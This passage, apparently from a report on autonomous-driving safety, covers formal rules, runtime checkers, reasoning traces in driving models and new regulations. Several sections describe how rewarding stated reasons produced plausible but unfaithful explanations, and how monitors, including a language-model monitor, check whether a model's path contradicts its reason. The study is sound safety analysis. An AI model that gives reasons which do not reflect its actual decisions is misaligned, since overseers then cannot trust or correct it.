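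A front car can break the first condition without braking, by hitting a broken-down lorry and stopping instantly. In the worst case, a car following at 40 metres and braking at only 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with 2.5 metres to spare. The rules set only a minimum braking rate, so a car that brakes harder can avoid some crashes that the proof doesn't rule out.

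Mobileye defines a safe sideways distance in the same way, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, on a road where all the lanes are parallel, no cars collide if every car follows the rules. Each car can work out its limits against one neighbour at a time and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation small in heavy traffic. The limits can conflict at junctions and merges, so RSS adds rules about who has priority. The guarantees in Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, likewise hold "when all agents comply with RSS".

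*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had expressed the rules in equations of motion without formalising them logically, so nobody could derive their consequences. Two years later, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to produce a computer-checked proof that cars following the rules don't collide. The proof covers only movement along the lane. The paper also converts the model into code to which the proof still applies, and compares simulated cars with the model.

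The RSS proof holds for any driver, learned or not, but it starts from the positions and speeds of other road users and assumes they are correct. The proofs that Ghalan and colleagues produced for steering networks started from camera images, but held only for a small network on particular roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore handle perception separately. Their target is one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles for each version of the planning software. They reject simulation as a substitute because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's crashes may still not model how people react to a strange manoeuvre that only the next version makes. They use the proof so that planning does not have to be validated by mileage.

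The paper proposes measuring perception errors on recordings, since what the sensors pick up depends little on how the car drives. It estimates that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough if at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. As in other two-channel designs, the second subsystem reduces the amount of driving needed only if the two fail independently.

### Mobileye's case against pure end-to-end learning

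This reliance on independence goes back to a short paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), whose theoretical result Salay and colleagues cited against end-to-end driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua asked how many examples a developer needs to validate a driving system. For a single network that should fail with probability at most ε, the number is on the order of 1/ε, in line with the 3/n rule.

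In a system with separate modules, a harmful failure may require several things to go wrong together. For example, the camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an event approximately independent of the earlier ones if those make it at most c times as likely. For T such events with probabilities P₁ to P_T, the probability of harm is at most

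c^T · P₁ · P₂ · … · P_T

For three events with probabilities of about one in a million each and c = 1.1, this comes to roughly 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The developer needs only a few million examples, enough to show that each event is that rare on its own, and never has to observe all three together.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a value for c instead of measuring it. In the earlier example of two channels whose failures sometimes coincided, c was 100. Measuring it directly would take the amount of driving that the method is supposed to save.

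Two other assumptions are open to doubt. The paper assumes that a camera is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and rare types usually appear at the side of the road. But an overturned lorry across the lane is both rare and in a dangerous position. The paper also assumes that a car almost never fails when all its modules work, and gives a burst tyre as an exception. Waymo's school-bus fault, which arose from how two features combined, looks like another exception.

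The mathematics supports a second channel more than it supports modules, because a developer can put an end-to-end network in one channel and an independent checker in the other, and multiply their failure probabilities in the same way.

Mobileye later argued that imitation raises a problem of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its makers want. A network that learns by copying people favours common but wrong behaviour over correct behaviour that is rare. Tesla's unfinished version 12 fits this description because it rolled through a stop sign, as most human drivers do, whereas a written rule to stop would apply however few drivers followed it.

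The argument applies to networks that simply imitate human drivers, and less to those trained on selected recordings or rewarded in simulation for stopping fully. Mobileye's written rules help only where someone can specify the right behaviour in advance. The company also sells driving systems built on its own approach, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### The parallel stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

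The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance for city streets as well as motorways. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes it as the company's first for urban point-to-point driving in Western markets. According to Nvidia, its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical" stack for redundancy and guardrails. The end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, one of Nvidia's reasoning models.

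In TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle Xinzhou Wu interview*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Alpamayo's intelligence but added that "we don’t know what it can’t do". For that reason, he called the classical stack, the older software Nvidia is keeping, "incredibly important".

Published accounts differ on how the car chooses between the stacks. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to a simpler and safer guardrail system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon, a less established outlet, reports in *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) that the car compares the stacks' paths and picks the safest and most comfortable one, which is usually the network's.

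If the evaluator relies on the network's own confidence, a network that is confident but wrong keeps control of the car. An evaluator that compares the two paths could catch that mistake, but it should discard every unsafe path before it considers comfort. Otherwise, it could choose a smooth path over a safer one that brakes hard. Nvidia may well check safety first, but neither account specifies the order.

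The evaluator also has to switch to the classical stack early enough for the car to stop. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian, and the classical stack takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs about 19 metres to stop. At 4 m/s², it needs about 31 metres. If the evaluator switches only when the pedestrian is 15 metres away, the classical stack can't prevent the crash, however carefully engineers verified it.

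### The safety assessments

Outside bodies have assessed several parts of Nvidia's system and the car. Nvidia (2025) announced the TÜV results in January 2025, and Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* repeats them alongside the Euro NCAP award.

| Assessor | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | Nvidia's cybersecurity processes, under ISO 21434 | Certified |
| TÜV SÜD | The operating system DriveOS 6.0, under ISO 26262 | Conforms at level D, the highest |
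| TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV, under UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems | Completed successfully |
| Euro NCAP | The CLA's crash protection and driver assistance | Highest overall score of 2025 |

These four results cover less than Huang suggested when he said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety certified. A certified operating system can run a network reliably and on time even if the network makes bad decisions. Euro NCAP's ratings cover functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. TÜV Rheinland's assessment came closest to the driving software, but Nvidia announced it a year before unveiling Alpamayo. None of the results shows how often the network proposes something dangerous or what share of those proposals the classical stack stops.

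On its DRIVE AV product page, Nvidia makes a narrower claim than Huang's. It uses "safety-certified" for the classical stack's perception and planning, and describes the end-to-end stack separately. This fits the design, in which only the checker has to meet the older standards.

According to Nvidia's safety report, the company also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects partners' systems against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and several UN regulations, including Regulation 171. Accreditation means that an outside body has examined how the laboratory works, but a carmaker that uses it is still having a supplier inspect its car. In October 2026, Nvidia introduced Halos SAFE, a framework for producing traceable safety evidence from simulation and physical tests. Such tests could measure how often the classical stack catches the network's mistakes.

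### GM's compound AI

General Motors wants more structure inside the learned driver as well as rules around it. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a design in which shared encoders combine the sensor data and separate decoders turn the result into readable tracks and maps. A trajectory generator receives both these readable outputs and the encoders' learned features. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. During training, the readable outputs also help reward progress and penalise collisions.

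This makes GM's design a set of jointly trained modules with a runtime checker, much like Waymo's. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues that guardrails around a pure end-to-end network improve safety but leave the network hard to inspect and validate. He offers the readable outputs as a solution, but, as with UniAD, the path may depend on information missing from them. GM also plans to distil one large system into every product, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, and would have to test each distilled version separately. Agarwal gives no test results.

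At a 2025 conference in Vienna, Mathias Pillin of Bosch also argued for keeping a structured architecture in the middle of an end-to-end system. An audience member asked how interpretable the connections between Bosch's modules were, and Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer.

### Errors the checker shares with the network

All these designs need an accurate description of the scene. If a pedestrian is missing from the checker's list, RSS does not restrict the car from driving into her. Smaller errors also matter. In the 40-metre example, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is actually 18, the safe distance is 45 metres, and the rear car is nearly five metres too close with no sign of danger.

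A safety checker is weakest when it gets its list of objects from the network it is checking. GM's guardrails can use outputs from the same encoders as the planned path, so if the encoders miss a pedestrian, both the path and the check can fail. UniAD's final optimiser, which relied on the network's own occupancy predictions, removed only about a quarter of the colliding plans.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls its checks on Alpamayo "independent", and the classical stack has its own perception software. But in the CLA, both stacks run on a single chip and the car relies on cameras and radar, according to Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026). Low sun could blind the cameras for both stacks at once, leaving only radar. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to cover the remaining risk.

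The usual reply is to use separate sensor channels. Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia plan to add lidar and a redundant computer to the S-Class, which they want to use as a Level 4 robotaxi, according to IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026). Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so its failures should have different causes from a camera's. A checker with its own lidar could stop for any solid object in the path without having to recognise pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki thought engineers could specify this kind of task completely. The two companies extended their Level 4 partnership in October 2026 but gave no launch date, according to Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

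Another reply is to build the sensors' known errors into the rules, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites a version of RSS that accounts for uncertain perception. If the front car's position may be wrong by a metre and its speed by 2 m/s, the safe distance in the example rises from 40 to 46 metres. This works for errors of a known size, but no margin makes up for an object that the sensors miss completely.

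In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*, the Munich researchers Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer (2024) reversed the arrangement on a real car. A modular stack drove while an end-to-end network rated the danger on a four-step scale. The system flagged a problem if the network's rating became more serious and the modular stack didn't slow down. In one run, a partly hidden pedestrian walked into the road. The network detected the danger, but the modular stack failed to react properly and the safety driver took over.

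The run shows that a second driver of a different kind can catch a mistake even when the two share sensors. It also casts doubt on the main advantage of modular stacks, because Kaljavesi and colleagues couldn't trace the fault to a single module and suspected a combination of several. But they evaluated the method only qualitatively, on one test track, so they didn't measure how often it catches mistakes. The two drivers also weren't fully separate, since the network learned partly from objects the modular stack had detected.

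### Needless braking and dangers without a rule

In the same tests, the modular stack correctly steered around a parked vehicle while the network kept to the middle of the lane, and their disagreement caused a false alarm. Comparing their steering never revealed a real problem.

False alarms add up quickly because a checker runs constantly. A checker that tests ten plans a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, it brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. If the network proposes one dangerous plan every 1,000 hours, the checker makes 36 needless interventions for each necessary one. Needless braking is itself dangerous because the driver behind may be following too closely, a risk recognised in the hazard analysis for SMIRK.

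RSS reduces the problem by not requiring a car to keep enough distance for every possible cut-in. If another car cuts into the 40-metre gap, the rules make that driver responsible for the danger, though the car behind must still make room if it can do so without causing another crash. Engineers can also make the response gradual, starting with a small reduction in speed. Neither measure helps when the sensors detect an object that isn't there.

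A checker built only to prevent collisions also misses some kinds of bad driving. A car can keep every distance RSS requires while passing a stopped school bus with no child nearby, running a red light at an empty intersection, or waiting forever behind a parked van. Developers can add rules for the bus and the light, but each rule needs a reliable detector, either for the bus's flashing signals or for the colour of the relevant traffic light, and a lidar that detects solid objects can provide neither. For these rules, the checker again depends on cameras and learned perception, and on a measured error rate as evidence that it works.

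## Driving models that state their reasons

A runtime checker can stop a dangerous action without anyone knowing why the network proposed it. Alpamayo, the model in the CLA's end-to-end stack, also produces a reasoning trace, text that gives reasons for the car's action, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing". If those are the real reasons, engineers can read why the car braked or didn't, and so regain some of what they lost when an end-to-end model replaced separate modules.

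### Wayve's LINGO models

Wayve built early models of this kind. It trained LINGO-1 on commentary from expert drivers who described their actions as they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. LINGO-1 only commented, but LINGO-2 also drove. Its language model received the processed camera images, the car's speed and the route, and produced both a trajectory and a commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*.

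Wayve's researchers also tested whether such text is true. In *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people answered 96.6% of questions about short driving videos truthfully, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. But a model can describe a street correctly without basing its driving on that description. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Wayve authors, argues that question answering helps in driving only if the answers are aligned with the car's actions.

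### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs text and movement. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. A language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a reason of about 40 tokens. A second network then generates the path as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the car's acceleration and the path's curvature for one tenth of a second. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, and writing the reason takes 70 of them.

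The second network can use the language model's internal values for the images and the car's motion, as well as those for the stated reason. Information about a pedestrian can therefore affect the path without passing through the stated reason, much as it can bypass the decoded boxes in UniAD.

Nvidia used 700,000 labelled video segments, which it calls the Chain of Causation dataset, to train the model to give reasons. A human annotator first finds the moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. The annotator then lists anything in the two seconds before that moment that might have mattered, such as a red light or a stopped car. After finishing this list, the annotator uses the six seconds after the moment to choose the driver's decision from a fixed set, with at most one entry for speed and one for steering, and writes a sentence linking the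 decision to its causes. This order keeps events that the model couldn't yet have seen out of the reasons. AI models such as GPT-5 label most of the data by a similar procedure.

The labels are still guesses made from video, since nobody asked the drivers why they braked. A model trained on them learns to give a reason that fits what a driver did.

### Training for agreement

After training the model to imitate these reasons and the drivers' paths, Nvidia used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For one reward, another AI model scored each reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A second reward measured whether the model's path agreed with its stated reason. A program converted the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the action described in the text. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and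 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect on a small version of the model.

| Training | Score for reasons | Agreement of reason and path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

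When Nvidia rewarded a driving model only for its stated reasons, the reasons improved greatly but matched the model's driving less often. Well-argued reasons are therefore not evidence that the car will do what they describe.

Learning to give reasons improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. But a model that produced short action labels instead of reasons averaged 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain was possible without stated reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene.

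These gains don't show that the stated reasons determine how the car drives. Training the network to produce explanations may have helped it extract more information from the images, which would improve the planned path regardless of the explanations' content.

### A red light and a car ahead

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action. Nvidia's agreement reward compares only actions, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation can score as well as a faithful one. A trace that reads "stop for the red light" gets the full reward whenever the car stops, even if something other than the light caused the stop.

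A driving model can state a reason that had no effect on its path. Suppose its car follows another towards a red light. The car ahead brakes, the model's trace reads "stop for the red light", and its path ends a few metres behind the other car. The model may nevertheless have learned only to follow the car ahead, in which case the traffic light has no effect on the path. This is a form of causal confusion. It can arise because, in recordings where both cars stop at a red light, the traffic light and the lead car's brake lights predict the driver's braking equally well.

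Nvidia's labelling rules make this trace less likely, because annotators must name the stopped car instead of the light when another car is first in the queue. But the rule only governs what the model learns to write, so engineers have to change the scene to find out what the path depends on.

| Scene | If the light affects the path | If only the car ahead does |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead stops | Stops | Stops |
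| Red light, no car ahead | Stops | Drives through |
| Red light, car ahead drives through | Stops | Drives through |

Engineers can also change the trace to "keep speed because the light is green" without changing the scene. If the car still stops, the words aren't controlling its path in this scene. The test doesn't identify what is, because the red light could still be affecting the path directly through the images.

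### Changing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both kinds of test. In the first, they kept the camera images fixed, edited the model's own reason and generated a new path. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

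effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after rewording, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the results for three models on 349 real driving events.

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.22 m | 0.01 m | 0.67 m |
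| Rewrite it with a wrong decision | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 0.26 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 0.11 m |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m | 2.58 m |

A wrong decision in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, so the text has some influence. But deleting the text had almost no more effect than rewording it, which suggests that the model can usually find the same path from its other inputs and that the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. AutoVLA, a model from another research group, depended more on having some text than on its content.

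Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons influence its actions. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also found that they do. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) inserted reasons that called for contradictory actions and found that the model's path didn't change at all. They tested only one scene, however, and an average effect of 0.64 metres is compatible with no effect in many scenes.

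How often a model's actions match its stated reasons doesn't show how much the reasons influence the actions. Manalu and colleagues also checked how often a model went to the side named in its own unedited reason. AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74 cases, although the content of its reasons had little influence on its path. Alpamayo 1.5's path responded more to the content, but it went to the named side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. *VLADriveBench* found a similar contrast between Alpamayo 1.5 and the model ORION, whose reasons matched its actions well but had no effect on them.

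The figure of 71 in 155 may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction from the sideways position of the path's endpoint, which also depends on how the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which a trace called for a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane, as stated.

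### Changing the scene

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object named in the model's reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show.

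The path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the new text described nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. When the researchers put false information in the text accompanying the images, the model described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false text.

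Chembu and colleagues compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Scores on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the human driver's path (r = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on answered 70.6% correctly. Some of the shortfall may come from formatting, because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong, but training a model to drive can evidently make it worse at explaining driving.

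Developers could try to train directly for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward from a separate model that judges whether the reasoning is faithful. The result depends on how well that model can tell faithful reasons from merely plausible ones.

A more drastic solution is to let the path depend only on the text. The stated reason would then have to be faithful, but 40 tokens can't record the position and speed of every road user, so the system would lose information, as modular systems do when one module passes its output to the next.

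### Traces in a safety case

A trace can help with debugging even if nobody has shown it to be faithful. Suppose a car runs a red light and its logged trace reads "continue, the light is green". This gives engineers a specific error to investigate. They can replay the scene with a clearer light, or with the car ahead removed, and see which change makes the car stop. Incident investigators could do the same if the developer kept the sensor recordings and the exact version of the model. Without the replay, the trace is no better evidence of the cause than the auxiliary outputs of Tesla's network.

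Traces can also reveal, while the car is moving, that its path doesn't match its stated reason. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulation. They rejected 50 of the reasons as unreliable, 43 of them for relying on something the images didn't support, such as a car "ahead" that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their reasons.

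The best automatic monitor tested used a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check whether the stated reason agreed with the planned path, given the shape of the lane. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. At ten plans a second, that would be about two false alarms every second, though the scenes were chosen for variety and ordinary driving might produce fewer. People had also removed the unreliable reasons beforehand, which the car would have to do itself.

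A trace doesn't have to be faithful to be used this way. The model that only follows the car ahead may reach a red light with no car in front. If its trace reads "stop for the red light" but its path drives through, the monitor can detect the conflict and raise an alarm. The check works as long as the text is right when the path is wrong. Training for agreement could weaken this check, because Nvidia's agreement reward is the same whether the model corrects the path to match the text or changes the text to match a wrong path. The separate reward for good reasons discourages changing the text this way during training, but nothing enforces it on the road.

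A trace can't support the claim that the car stops at red lights because it detects them, unless tests have shown that its reasons are faithful. A car could give the correct reason for a thousand recorded stops while only copying the traffic ahead. Engineers would learn more by removing the vehicle ahead from 300 of those scenes and checking that the car still stops. If it stopped in all 300, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate in such scenes below 1% with 95% confidence. That evidence would be just as strong for a network that gives no reasons, so the trace would have helped only by suggesting what to test.

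## New standards and regulations for learned driving

Removing the vehicle ahead from 300 scenes tests a car's behavior, and engineers can run that test on any driving software. Many older vehicle rules instead specify design. The American brake standard, for example, requires a foot control even if a car can stop well without one. Rule-makers for automated driving have moved away from prescribing design and now ask manufacturers for an argument that the car is safe and a record of how it performs on the road.

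Because fully automated driving systems are so complex, the European Union's 2022 rules for vehicles that use them supplement performance tests with the manufacturer's own documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The rules also require a safety management system. ISO followed in 2024 with a document on AI in road vehicles, and the United Nations in 2026 with a regulation on automated driving.

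### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the specification covers AI inside the vehicle, mainly machine learning, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk.

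The specification adds an AI life cycle to the V-shaped sequence of ISO 26262. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which engineers identify AI-specific hazards, define the AI component's boundaries and interfaces, and check the quality and coverage of the training and test data. Once the component is in use, they monitor it and use what they learn in further development.

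One hazard for a pedestrian detector might be failing to detect a child at dusk. The engineers would require enough images of children at dusk in both the training and the test data, and measure how often the detector misses them. Such data requirements partly replace a complete specification of a pedestrian, which nobody can write. On the road, a monitor would flag images unlike any in the data, and each missed child would become a new example. SMIRK's developers had worked in much the same way two years earlier.

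In an end-to-end network, a single component does all the driving, so engineers can set requirements for the data and the driving but not for anything in between. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't appear to address this case. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj et al., 2025) lists it among the standards that lack specific provisions for foundation models, the large general models on which many new driving networks are based. According to the same paper, ISO/PAS 8800 requires safety analysis in every phase of development, but its guidance covers existing techniques, most of which start from a list of components. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) finds that end-to-end driving still lacks a dedicated framework.

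### Hazard analysis without modules

One such technique is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the components, write down how each can fail, and score each failure. Another is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An end-to-end network would be a single box in the tree, labelled something like "network plans a wrong path", with nothing below it. Three papers from 2025 try to add levels below that box, each by dividing up a different thing.

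Kou and colleagues start from a third technique, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a control loop. For every control action, engineers ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Their method, UniSTPA, extends these questions to decisions made before the car exists. It divides development into information gathering, data preparation, closed-loop training, verification and deployment, and treats choices such as which training scenes to use as control actions. It also divides the model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning.

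In their case study of a Level 3 motorway system, Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe actions, nine of which occur before verification. In one, the designers leave out traffic weaving between lanes at slip roads. In another, training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small debris, which Kou and colleagues trace to too few examples, careless labels or an unsuitable network design. The resulting requirements include a dedicated dataset with labelling standards for small obstacles.

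They did this analysis on paper, without a car or a simulator, so it shows that the method prompts engineers to write such hazards down, but not that the listed hazards are the important ones. The requirements are vague. One calls for a "comprehensive scenario library" of merging traffic, which can't be tested as pass or fail, whereas SMIRK's detector had to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. UniSTPA covers only jointly trained modules. For a single network like Tesla's, engineers could still analyse the stages of development but would have no internal modules to examine.

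Pitale and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, divide the network by its stages of computation. Their example combines parts of GAIA-2, Wayve's video generator, with parts of a similar research model, GenAD. The combined network has an encoder that compresses the camera images, a denoiser that predicts the coming scene, and a planner that outputs the path. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. Then they add safeguards and score the failure again.

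| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | Score | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser running at reduced precision invents an obstacle | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Network mispredicts how other road users will move | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data lack new road users, such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Planner proposes a physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 | 50 |

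The scores are expert judgements. In all eight failures that Pitale and colleagues rescore, severity and occurrence stay the same and the detection score drops to 1, the best possible. The improvement therefore comes entirely from assuming that the safeguards will catch almost everything, which developers would have to show by testing.

The main safeguards are runtime checkers. One estimates the network's uncertainty, another rejects physically impossible paths, and an arbiter chooses among the paths that pass. This closely resembles Huang's description of the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In the fault tree, some failures that could cause a crash alone now do so only if a checker also fails. The benefit again depends on the two failing independently.

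Dividing a network into parts by the computation each performs doesn't restore the old requirements for individual tasks either. An encoder processes pedestrians, lanes and puddles together, so engineers can list ways it might fail but can't test its pedestrian detection separately. The method also requires access to the network's internal design, which a carmaker buying software from a supplier may not have.

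Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, propose a framework that divides the development process into parts without dividing the network itself. It uses Assurance 2.0, a way of writing safety cases that adds "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim "the car passes every generated test" might be that the test generator and the driving network learned from the same recordings. Whoever writes the safety case must answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

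Chen and colleagues divide development into 15 steps, grouped under requirements, testing and the period after deployment. For each step, the manufacturer argues that the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment were suitable, and that it measured each of these properly. That makes ten arguments per step, or at least 150 in all, so the team keeps them in spreadsheets.

Chen and colleagues filled in three of the 15 spreadsheets for Wayve's end-to-end system. The one on testing staff cites the test manager's CV as evidence that she is suitable, backed by a report checking her qualifications. Other entries cite audit reports and, for training data, a score from OASISS, the dataset-coverage framework. The three spreadsheets contain no defeaters and no results on how safely the car drives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures can't support arguments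 from complex evidence. A manufacturer could complete all 150 arguments for a network that runs red lights if its tests didn't reveal the fault.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

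Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the end of 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in roughly a month, which doesn't fit the treaty's procedure.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global version. The draft's main requirement is a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets safety objectives, identifies and reduces hazards, and shows that it has tested the system well enough for its operational design domain. The remaining risk must not be unreasonable.

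The manufacturer must also run a safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's service, with regular audits by its own staff and by outsiders. Auditors would examine, for example, who decides that a retrained network is ready for release and what evidence they need.

Testing combines simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. Wayve, for example, would have to show how closely its driving network's behaviour in generated video matches its behaviour on real streets. The authority can also demand demonstrations or further tests.

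Once cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report those events to the authorities and revise its list of hazards. Each car carries a data recorder that records in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data. Like Tesla's logs, this data may not show why an end-to-end network ran a red light.

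The draft doesn't require modules or any other particular technology, so a single network needs no exemption of the kind Tesla sought under Article 39. It also sets no numerical limits for performance. Instead, it states, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system should reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

Some of the terms are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records a proposal in May to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules in September, and that the UN plans at least two rounds of amendments.

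The global version doesn't change American law by itself, and Sidley expects the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its regulations. NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027 about possible chapters on topics including safety cases and safety management (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### China's carmakers and the driver-assistance standard

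Chinese companies adopted end-to-end driving within months of Tesla's version 12. XPeng announced its system in May 2024, with separate networks for perception, planning and interpreting unusual scenes. Huawei, which supplies several carmakers, followed in August with one network for perception and another for prediction and planning. In October, Li Auto began sending customers a single driving network, supported by a slower vision-language model. XPeng and Huawei kept a boundary between perception and planning that Li Auto's driving network lacked.

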